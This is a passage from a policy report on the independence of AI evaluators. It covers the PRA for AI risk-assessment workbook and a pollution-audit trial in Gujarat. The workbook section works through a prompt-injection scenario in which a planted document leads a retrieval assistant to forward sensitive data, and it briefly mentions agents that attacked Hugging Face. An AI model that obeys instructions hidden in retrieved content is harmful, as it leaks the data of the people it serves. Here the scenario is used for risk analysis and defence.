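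This pressure has affected what METR publishes. In its report on the agents that four developers use internally, METR tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that a company could have left the project silently at any time. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that they are false. But METR could probably have told a regulator more about which of the four companies was the most careless.

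Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market price. It won't accept pay that depends on the result, or separate grants or investments from a company it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules deal with bribes and side payments, but Apollo still has a reason to want the next contract.

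Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators, who come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release. Of the current arrangements, this one looks most like Andersen's, because Accenture could lose other business if its evaluators embarrassed Anthropic. Faculty's staff may well do honest work, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether a favourable report was candid. Anthropic says it is paying because the work is urgent, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

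Other reviewers depend on donors. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks. Its *Funders* lists donations from Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. An organisation that relies heavily on one donor might hesitate to publish a result the donor would dislike, which could be a reassuring one if the donor worries about AI risk. Some reviewers also raise money from investors. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August, and its investors will expect it to find paying customers.

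### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even a reviewer with independent funding needs AI company employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026, and they disagree with the company about the reason. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak, OpenAI's contact for METR's investigators, wrote that the company said it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

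Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The three researchers' open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before he shared them (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT staff to remove her access afterwards.

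OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In the same statement, printed in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

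Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not published its evidence, though it may have good legal reasons for keeping an employment matter private. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz is suspicious of the company because of its record, but accepts that the public facts are consistent with anything from a pretext to a breach that left OpenAI no choice but to fire them. The three researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to keep its models monitorable and to protect open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, but Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whatever it thought.

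The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly to METR even if OpenAI's account is true. An engineer who sees METR's main contact lose his job, reportedly over how he talked to METR, has good reason to tell it less. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with such groups.

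Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, but in November the company chose METR as one of its four assessors. OpenAI's lists of approved contacts meet part of the letter's request, because employees on a list know that they may talk.

### The audit trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects reviewers comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, the state's High Court required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution.

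On paper, the audit system had many of the safeguards that reformers now want for AI. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants paid only about 24,000 for an audit, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

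Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of them, they changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when or where they would happen.
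- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, and near the end of the experiment the college staff took readings at a sample of them too. For particulates (soot and dust), the auditors had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the college staff found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

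The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants also became cleaner, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.)

The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and only the fall in water pollution was statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The average effect also depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings were genuine because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

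Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported higher pollution at plants under the new system than at plants that hired them directly. This makes it unlikely that the new system worked just by attracting more honest auditors.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got them all together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay helped, but no randomly chosen group got the other three changes without it. Duflo and colleagues also think that some of the changes would fail alone. For example, if a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can still look for a lenient one.

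### What carries over to AI

The most transferable lesson is that somebody has to check the auditors' work. Gujarat already rotated auditors and threatened them with the loss of their certificates, but this achieved little because nobody measured whether they told the truth. Back-checks would be fairly easy for some AI tests. A second evaluator could take the same snapshot of a model and repeat a random fifth of the first evaluator's requests for help with weapons. If the first reported that the model refused 99% of requests and the second found 90%, somebody could investigate the difference.

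Evaluators also need enough money and time to do the job. The auditors in Gujarat were underpaid, while AI evaluators are often short of time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Even a well-paid evaluator may have to cut corners, much as the Gujarat auditors did, if it has only four days of access.

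Paying evaluators for accuracy would be much harder to copy. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant, but nobody can measure the chance that a company will lose control of its agents. If a fund paid evaluators for agreeing with a second evaluator, both would be encouraged to use the same familiar tests. If models had learned to recognise those tests, the evaluators would agree and both be wrong. Pay should therefore depend on accuracy only for results that others can repeat, such as refusal rates, and not for overall judgements of risk.

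Random assignment is difficult in such a small field. The few dozen AI evaluation organisations worldwide are almost as numerous as the 42 audit firms Gujarat had in the first year of the trial, but the Gujarat firms all did the same job. SecureBio specialises in biology and Apollo in deception, so assigning evaluators at random would often send the wrong specialist. There are also very few frontier developers, so an evaluator who annoys OpenAI may lose access to a large part of the industry, whereas an auditor in Gujarat who annoyed one plant had hundreds of others to work for.

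The Gujarat auditors also had legal backing. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure, and in the year before the trial the regulator had cut off water or electricity at least once to about 10% of the plants. METR has no comparable backing in most of its work. Like the auditors under central payment, it doesn't get its income from the companies it assesses, but it still feels pressure to keep them happy. A legal right of access would probably help evaluators like METR more than a new source of money.

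### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State assignment of reviewers | The developer's choice of a friendly reviewer | Too little time or access, unless the law guarantees both | Officials need the expertise to choose well, and may have favourites |
| Pooled funding | Dependence on one company's fees | Dependence on its permission to enter | Someone has to run the fund and make companies pay |
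| Licences the state can revoke | Bad work that somebody detects | Bias that nobody checks for | Repeat testing, and fewer reviewers after each revocation |
| Bans on equity | A direct gain from the company's success | Hopes of a job there | Fewer experienced people to hire |
| Legal protection | Punishment for speaking out | Quiet exclusion from future work | Disputes over which information was really secret |

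California's November report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations itself. This comes closest to solving Bauer-Kahan's problem, because an evaluator would no longer need the developer to choose it again. But a legal requirement may make developers less helpful. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. OpenAI invited the Hugging Face investigators back twice though no law required it, and it might cooperate less with an inspector it hadn't chosen. That drawback seems acceptable for routine assessments, and developers could still invite other evaluators for deeper work.

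A cheaper step would be to give more than one group access. In the open letter they signed in September, more than 200 researchers asked companies to give several evaluation groups the same access that company safety staff have. A group that softened its findings would then risk another group publishing them in full.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose the assessors as well as pay them, so developers would not choose their own. They want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund, but a compulsory levy would be safer because a company that contributes voluntarily can threaten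 to stop.

California's report also recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, rather than to evaluators, so the surcharge would make audits more expensive without making auditors more independent.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who wants the government to license verifiers, told CNBC that without government oversight verifiers might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep the labs' business. He is probably right about the danger, but Gujarat's auditors had government certificates and still did this. The threat of losing a licence is useful only if the state regularly repeats some of the licensed firms' work. Revoking a licence would also be a hard decision in a field this small, because the firm might be one of the few that can test for a particular danger.

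A complete ban on equity would exclude many former lab employees, who know best where problems might be hidden. Apollo's rule excludes fewer people, because a researcher who owns shares in one company can still assess its rivals, though that researcher may gain if a rival does badly. Neither rule covers an evaluator who hopes to work at a lab. A compulsory waiting period before taking such a job would help, but it would make evaluation a less attractive career, and Barnes says very high pay at AI companies already hurts METR's recruiting.

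Legal protection would help the people whom the other remedies mostly leave out. California's report recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. In a case like the one at OpenAI, such a law could let a judge examine the company's evidence in private and decide whether its stated reason was genuine. The law shouldn't protect someone who mishandled secrets for no good purpose, and a court can judge that better than people reading rival posts on X.

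Researchers who have no agreement with a developer need a different kind of protection. At a 2024 workshop described on the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that laws protecting people who test software security should also explicitly cover research on AI problems such as bias and harmful outputs. Amit Elazari of OpenPolicy pointed to the success of "safe harbour" agreements in security research, in which a company promises not to take legal action against people who test its products in good faith. A researcher with an ordinary account and this protection needs no invitation from the developer and has no contract to lose. But she couldn't have seen the agents that attacked Hugging Face until they had left the developer's systems.

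## How a shared workbook records an assessment

A reviewer with good access and no reason to please the developer still has to write the judgement down so that other people can check it. Without a common format, even careful judgements are hard to compare, as METR's verdicts on Anthropic's February and August Risk Reports were. Regulators haven't supplied such a format. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts don't agree on what it is.

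One candidate for a shared workbook is the PRA for AI workbook, a spreadsheet from the nonprofit Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA). The project's website lists its intended users as developers, evaluators, auditors, risk managers, safety researchers and oversight bodies. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains the method. Assessors describe ways an AI system could cause harm, rate how severe and how likely each one is, and record their reasons. The spreadsheet then combines the ratings into a report card.

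### What comes from nuclear power and aerospace

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers combine estimates for each event in a chain that leads to harm. The method became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the landmark assessment in nuclear power. According to Jackson and colleagues, it was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

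An event tree starts from one thing going wrong, such as a loss of coolant, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree starts from the disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and traces back to the broken parts and human errors that could combine to cause it.

Other experts disputed the study's numbers, but according to the forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, regulators still learned from it that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures they had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later developed from events of this kind. Estimating probabilities also let the Commission set a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. For a country with 100 reactors, that would mean less than one case a century on average.

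Wisakanto and colleagues keep the chains of events, both kinds of tree, and the practice of combining data with structured expert judgement. But they lack the engineers' best source of numbers. An engineer can look up how often a type of pump fails and work out from the plant's design what happens next, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Further training changes how the network behaves, and it may fail in a way that nobody put in the tree. The harm may also spread through hospitals, markets or elections, which have no failure rates to look up either.

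### Bands instead of single numbers

Assessors who use the workbook choose a band for the chance of a disaster, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, rather than an exact figure such as 0.4%. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an exact figure for something that has never happened would be falsely precise. A broad band also saves assessors from working out a separate margin of error for every estimate.

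The disadvantage of bands is that estimates in the same band can differ tenfold, while two nearly identical estimates can fall in different bands. This matters little if the assessor only wants to find the worst few dangers, but a lot if a regulator forbids everything above a certain level.

Wisakanto and colleagues also accept less detail about each danger to cover more of them. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" over an excellent answer to the wrong one. That seems sensible for a first look at a general-purpose model. But a developer that already knows its model is most dangerous in cybersecurity would probably learn more from a deeper study of cyberattacks.

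### Choosing a maturity level

Before starting, the assessors choose one of eleven Assessment Maturity Levels (AMLs), which determine how much ground they will cover. (They are unrelated to the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed for audits.) Four of the eleven show the range:

| Level | What the assessors examine | Combinations of features | How harm spreads through society |
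|---|---|---|---|
| AML-008 | A chosen range of feature groups | No | No |
| AML-010 | Feature groups | No | No |
| AML-120 | Feature groups, with individual features in mind | Yes | No |
| AML-221 | Individual features | Yes | Yes |

Wisakanto and colleagues recommend AML-120 for a standard assessment because of the number of combinations. The workbook's list has ten groups, which make 45 possible pairs, and 61 individual features, which make 1,830 pairs.

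A company that wanted a reassuring result could choose AML-008 and leave out the group that worried it most. It would have some trouble hiding this, because the workbook generates a code that records the level, the version of the method, and whether a team or one person did the work. For example, "AML-120-v0.9.1-alpha-T" means a team assessed the system at AML-120. Wisakanto and colleagues strongly recommend having a team do the assessment.

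The assessors then fill in the system's name and version, who they are, what access they had, and whether the results cover one build or a whole series of models. They also state their assumptions about the system, such as "no direct internet access", and the period over which they will estimate probabilities, such as one year or five.

### Scanning the system for dangers

The workbook calls features of the system and its surroundings "aspects" and sorts them into four categories:

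- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as reason, plan or act on its own.
- Domain knowledge is expertise that could help someone do harm, for instance in biology or software engineering.
- Affordances are the access, tools and settings through which the system acts.
- Impact domains are what the system could damage, from one person's health to a whole ecosystem.

Assessors go through the list in order, which should stop them from examining only widely discussed dangers. For each aspect, they imagine it at the highest plausible level for this system, hold everything else fixed, and consider what new harm becomes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis, because it shows where one missing ability is all that prevents a harm.

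They also want assessors to look for two sources of harm that people tend to consider separately. A system can be good at something nobody wants it to do, or bad at something people rely on it for. The combination may be worse than either. For example, an assistant that reads documents very well but can't tell information from instructions may carry out an order that a stranger has hidden in an email.

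The method includes nine-step scales of ability, along with example harms for each group of aspects. The lower steps are useful because an assessor can test whether a model predicts the direct results of its own actions. Some of the upper steps are hard to take seriously. Step 8 for a system's understanding of the world extends to "abstract, transcendent or alternate planes of existence", and it is unclear what test could show that a model had reached that step.

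Assessors decide when they have looked hard enough at an aspect and write down why they stopped. They do not have to find a fixed number of scenarios.

### Writing a scenario

A scenario needs a starting event, such as a broken machine in a factory. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* suggests several starting events for AI: a jailbreak by a hostile user, further training that changes the model's behaviour, a factual mistake, or a sudden jump in ability. The assessors then trace a "risk pathway" from the system to the harm. They can work forwards from an ability or backwards from a disaster, and doing both helps them notice missing steps.

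Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate the pathway with a poisoned document. The target is an assistant that looks things up in a store of documents before it answers. The pathway has six elements:

| Element | What it is | In this scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | The feature of the system where the trouble starts | The assistant can add outside documents to its own store ("autonomous data management") |
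| Source hazard | The first danger this feature creates | An attacker sends a document with misleading data or hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | A change on the way to the harm | The assistant processes the document and adds it to the store |
| Propagation operator | The way the danger passes on or grows | The assistant retrieves the document during a routine request and follows the instructions |
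| Terminal hazard | The last event before the harm | The assistant forwards sensitive data to someone who shouldn't have it |
| Terminal aspect | The part of life that suffers | Individuals' privacy and security |

A longer pathway could have many intermediate steps and several operators. The method lists operators to choose from, including small harms that accumulate, many copies of a system making the same mistake, and people becoming dependent on the system. Wisakanto and colleagues don't name an operator for the poisoned document, but "adversarial exploitation" fits, since the attacker designs an input to make the system do harm.

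The pathway is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because each step is a place to stop the attack. The company could have a person approve new documents, train the assistant to ignore instructions in them, or check what the assistant sends out.

### The severity bands

Assessors rate severity on a scale of six Harm Severity Levels, from HSL-1 to HSL-6. Each level has a minimum number of deaths, a minimum amount of financial damage, and descriptions of other harms, such as riots, wars and oil spills.

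| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| HSL-2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| HSL-3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| HSL-4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion (probably a misprint) | The Iraq War |
| HSL-5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
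| HSL-6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The minimum death counts come from multiplying consecutive Fibonacci numbers, starting at 21: 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. Wisakanto and colleagues round the results. The bands therefore get wider as the harm gets worse, from a 35-fold range of deaths at HSL-2 to more than 140-fold at HSL-5. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this pattern because harm from AI can cascade from a local incident to a global one, but nothing about AI requires Fibonacci numbers. They also adjusted the starting point until the levels looked practical.

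HSL-1, HSL-2, HSL-3 and HSL-5 all use a ratio of $10 million in damage per death. At that ratio, HSL-4 should start at $400 billion, but the published figure is $40 billion. One of the method's examples of HSL-4 harm is a $500 billion loss, which also suggests a missing zero. An assessor would rate a $100 billion loss as HSL-4 using the published table, but as HSL-3 if the higher figure is correct. The scale for lost jobs has a clearer mistake, since HSL-4 starts at 12 million people out of work for a year and HSL-5 at only 15,000.

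### The likelihood bands and the risk levels

Likelihood runs from LL-0 to LL-8 (Likelihood Level). From LL-8 down to LL-1, each level is ten times less likely than the one above it. The spreadsheet looks up the two ratings in a table and returns a risk level from 0 to 9:

| Likelihood of the harm within the chosen period | HSL-1 | HSL-2 | HSL-3 | HSL-4 | HSL-5 | HSL-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
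| LL-8: 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| LL-6: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| LL-5: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| LL-4: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| LL-3: 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| LL-2: 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
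| LL-1: 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| LL-0: less than 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The risk levels only roughly follow expected harm. A 1-in-100 chance of 700 deaths (7 expected deaths) and a 1-in-100-million chance of 500 million deaths (5 expected deaths) are both level 6. But a 1-in-10,000 chance of 3.5 million deaths is also level 6, even though it comes to 350 expected deaths.

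The scale has a gap between LL-1 and LL-0, so an assessor who thinks the chance of a global catastrophe is one in a billion has no level to choose. LL-1 would give a risk level of 6 and LL-0 would give 0. This is the biggest jump in the table, and the assessor has no guidance on which side to choose. In practice, few people could tell such small probabilities apart.

Wisakanto and colleagues give everyday examples of each band to help assessors understand them, but several are in the wrong band. They put rolling a double six three times in a row at LL-6, although the odds are 1 in 46,656, which is LL-4. They also appear to have swapped two poker hands, putting four of a kind (about 1 in 4,000) at LL-4 and a straight flush (about 1 in 70,000) at LL-5. These mistakes are easy to fix, but an assessor who relied on the dice example could rate a scenario a hundred times too likely or too unlikely.

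### Rating the poisoned document

Suppose a hospital group uses the assistant to answer staff questions, and the assessors choose a period of one year. All the numbers in this example are invented. The assessors estimate that attackers will send ten poisoned documents in the year. For each document, they estimate:

- a 1-in-2 chance that the assistant stores it;
- a 1-in-20 chance that the assistant later retrieves it and follows the instructions;
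- a 1-in-10 chance that the hospital's check on outgoing data misses the leak;
- a 1-in-5 chance that the leak costs at least $10 million, the minimum for HSL-1.

Each estimate after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the four estimates gives a 1-in-2,000 chance for each document. With ten documents, the chance of at least one such leak in the year is about 1 in 200 if the attempts are independent, which is LL-6. In the table, HSL-1 and LL-6 give a risk level of 3.

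If the assessors had chosen a five-year period and expected ten documents each year, the chance would be about 1 in 40. The likelihood would rise to LL-7 and the risk level to 4, even though the system was the same. Two assessments are therefore comparable only if they use the same period.

The method allows several ratings for one scenario, and a rarer but bigger leak might merit its own. Suppose only 1 leak in 125 costs $200 million or more, the minimum for HSL-2. The chance of such a leak over the year is then about 1 in 5,000. The ratings for this version, LL-5 and HSL-2, also give level 3.

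If the assistant leaked the records of only 50 patients and nobody died, the damage would probably be far below $10 million and below the lowest band. That is reasonable for a method meant to assess harm to society, but the hospital would need another way to assess ordinary privacy breaches.

### The entry log

The assessors write all of this in the Risk Assessment Entry Log. For each scenario, they record the steps, the ratings, the main assumptions, the quality of the evidence, possible biases, and how far the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. An entry for the poisoned document might contain the following, again with invented details:

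| Part of the entry | What the assessors write |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Every outgoing message goes through the data check |
| Evidence for "1 in 20" | Red-teamers hid instructions in 200 documents, and the assistant followed 10 |
| Quality of that evidence | Fair. The red-teamers had two days, and a patient attacker might do better |
| Evidence for "1 in 5" | The judgement of two staff members. No data |
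| Sensitivity | If the data check never works, the chance rises to about 1 in 20 and the risk level to 4 |
| Ratings | HSL-1, LL-6 |

The log may be more valuable than the resulting number, because readers can't argue with "level 3" on its own. The entry shows them that the estimate depends on a two-day test and a guess about costs, so they can decide which to check first.

Assessors can take evidence from almost any source, including safety cases, benchmarks and incident records. Wisakanto and colleagues warn against copying a test result directly into an estimate. If red-teamers got past a filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor should first consider how the test conditions differed from real use. Evidence that a model lacks a necessary ability can justify a much lower likelihood, though the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried to bring the ability out.

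Assessors in a team first make their estimates separately. If these differ a lot, they compare their reasons and may revise them, in a process adapted from the Delphi technique for collecting expert opinion. If well-justified estimates still differ, the highest one goes into the results. This makes the method more cautious, which seems right when the assessors are also the system's developers, but it also allows one very worried member with a good argument to decide the result.

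### The report card

When the log is complete, the spreadsheet produces the report card. It has one row for each group of aspects and separate columns for single aspects, combinations of aspects, and versions of both in which the assessors traced how harm spreads. Each cell shows the highest risk level among its scenarios.

"Autonomous data management" belongs to the Agency group. Suppose the assessors also consider Agency in combination with the tools the assistant can use, and discover that it can write to the document stores of partner hospitals. One poisoned document could then cause leaks at many of them. They estimate a 1-in-500 chance of at least $200 million in damage, which is HSL-2 and LL-6, or level 4. At AML-120 they don't trace how harm spreads, so two columns stay empty:

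| Aspect group | Single aspects | Single aspects, with spread | Combinations | Combinations, with spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Not assessed | 4 | Not assessed |

Taking the highest level keeps a dangerous scenario from being averaged out by many harmless ones, but it hides how many dangerous ones there are. If the assessors had found another Agency scenario at level 5, the 3 would disappear from the card. Twenty scenarios at level 5 would look the same as one. So the workbook also produces a dated copy of the whole log and a matrix that counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood. Wisakanto and colleagues want people to read the card together with both.

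Using the highest level as the score creates a less obvious problem. Adding a scenario can raise the risk score but never lower it, so the least thorough assessment could produce the best report card. Before comparing two cards, a reader should check how many scenarios each team considered and why it stopped.

The card can also group scenarios under six categories of harm to society: the social fabric, the economy, critical infrastructure, government, the environment and public health. The hospital leak fits none of them well, although it might erode trust. An organisation can define its own categories, so a privacy regulator could add one.

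The report card doesn't show whether a level of 4 is acceptable. The assessors have identified and analysed the risk, but someone else still has to set the limit. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that a risk level could trigger closer monitoring, compulsory safeguards or a halt to deployment, but their method doesn't specify which level should trigger which response.

### What each party would do with the workbook

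Wisakanto and colleagues describe what different users could gain from the method but don't assign the fields to anyone. The following division is one that would fit the five parties' jobs:

| Party | Fills in | Challenges | Reads most closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | System details, scenarios, estimates and evidence from its own tests | Outsiders' mistakes about how the system works | The steps that contribute most to the risk, to decide what to fix |
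| Risk manager | The period and the maturity level, before anyone has results | Low likelihoods, weak evidence and missing scenarios | The matrix, for clusters of serious scenarios |
| Independent evaluator | A log of its own, including its level of access, or test results for the developer's log | Assumptions and estimates that its tests contradict | The log, for scenarios worth testing |
| Auditor | Nothing in a log it is auditing | Whether the evidence exists and the assessors followed the chosen protocol | The assessment code, the reasons for stopping and the dated copy of the log |
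| Oversight body | Nothing, but it could prescribe the period, the maturity level and the categories | Omitted groups and assumptions that nobody has tested | The report card, then the log entries behind the highest levels |

In the hospital example, an evaluator might repeat the red-team test over a week instead of two days and find that the assistant follows hidden instructions in 1 document in 4. The chance of an expensive leak would rise to about 1 in 40 and the risk level to 4. Without repeating the test, an auditor could ask for the record of the original and might discover that the red-teamers had tested an older version of the assistant. A regulator could demand proof that every outgoing message goes through the check.

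Perhaps the best reason to share a workbook is that everyone would be arguing about the same line of the same log. A risk manager and an outside evaluator can then disagree about one estimate without repeating the whole assessment.

Sharing the full log would also expose the kind of details developers already withhold from reviewers. The workbook has a field for the assessors' access but does not specify how much they should get. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that restricted access to proprietary information can significantly limit the quality of an assessment. An evaluator with only a customer's access to the assistant would probably have to guess how well the outgoing check works.

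They also say it is crucial that assessors be honest and have independent incentives. Yet none of the ten fields for background information covers who paid for the assessment or who chose the assessors. Adding a field for each would be an easy improvement.

### An unfinished tool

CARMA released the first version of the workbook on 21 October 2024 and version 0.9.1 on 19 November, both as "alpha" versions (early releases for testing). The paper followed in April 2025. The project's website, PRA for AI, lists 0.9.1 as the current version and 0.9.2 as expected in June 2025.

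Wisakanto and colleagues describe the nine-step ability scales and the detailed lists of hazards as parts of the workbook, but the website lists both as planned updates. Experts who reviewed the method liked how it breaks scenarios into steps and records uncertainty. They also suggested exercises for assessors to practise estimating before they start. Adding these would be a good opportunity to correct the dice and poker examples.

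A full assessment takes a lot of work and requires knowledge of machine learning, security and whatever part of society the harm would affect. Wisakanto and colleagues admit that this can be too much for a small organisation or an urgent decision. An evaluator with four days before a release could hardly cover all ten groups of aspects properly.

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues called the method "robust and defensible". Anna Katariina Wisakanto co-wrote that paper too, so the endorsement isn't independent. CARMA has promised a detailed case study of a large AI model, but no completed workbook assessment of a frontier system appears to be public, whether from CARMA, a developer or a regulator.

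## Whether a shared workbook makes assessors agree

Assessors who share a workbook could agree on the fields they fill in, the hazards they consider, or the ratings they give. The PRA for AI workbook gives everyone the same fields and a common list of aspects to consider. But Wisakanto and colleagues say the individual hazards they supply are only illustrations, and assessors have to add hazards that suit the system. Two teams could therefore follow the method faithfully and still write different scenarios.

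Getting assessors to give the same ratings is harder. Wisakanto and colleagues intend the bands to make estimates consistent between assessors, but they accept that people with different expertise and assumptions may still disagree. There appear to be no public workbook assessments of frontier systems to compare, so the nearest evidence on how often assessors disagree comes from the chemical industry.

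### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant in a European project called ASSURANCE. The EU's Joint Research Centre at Ispra and the Danish laboratory Risø compared the results, which Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) describe in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. The teams came from organisations that did risk analysis professionally, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive. They shared the plant's documents, a site visit, a long question-and-answer session, assumptions and a reporting format.

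To find hazards, some teams worked backwards from a disaster, some asked what would happen if each device failed, and others went through the plant area by area with checklists. Their scenarios differed substantially in detail, but all seven teams found the most important hazardous events.

Their estimates were much further apart. One team expected the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks to break or disconnect about once in 270 years, and another about once in 7 million years. The project's summary table gives a somewhat narrower range for this accident, a factor of 14,000. The first estimate would fall in the workbook's band LL-6 and the second in LL-2. If such an accident caused HSL-2 harm, the first team would report a risk level of 4 and the second 0.

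The teams agreed more closely on how the risks ranked. Six estimated probabilities, and all six put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents. The seventh counted how many independent things would have to go wrong, and put the rupture among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting the barriers to an accident is of little use unless someone also judges how good each barrier is.

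The teams also disagreed about the consequences. If one of the pressurised tanks burst, the gas could kill people up to 570 metres away by one team's calculation and 3,800 metres by another's. A planner deciding where to allow houses would get very different advice from the two. Yet all the teams that calculated the risk to the surrounding population found that it exceeded the limit the project used for comparison, partly because the organisers had invented an unusually dense population near the plant. Assessors whose estimates differ a hundredfold can agree that a system is unacceptable, but only if its risk is far above the limit. They would probably disagree about an AI model whose risk was close to the limit.

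### Why the estimates differed

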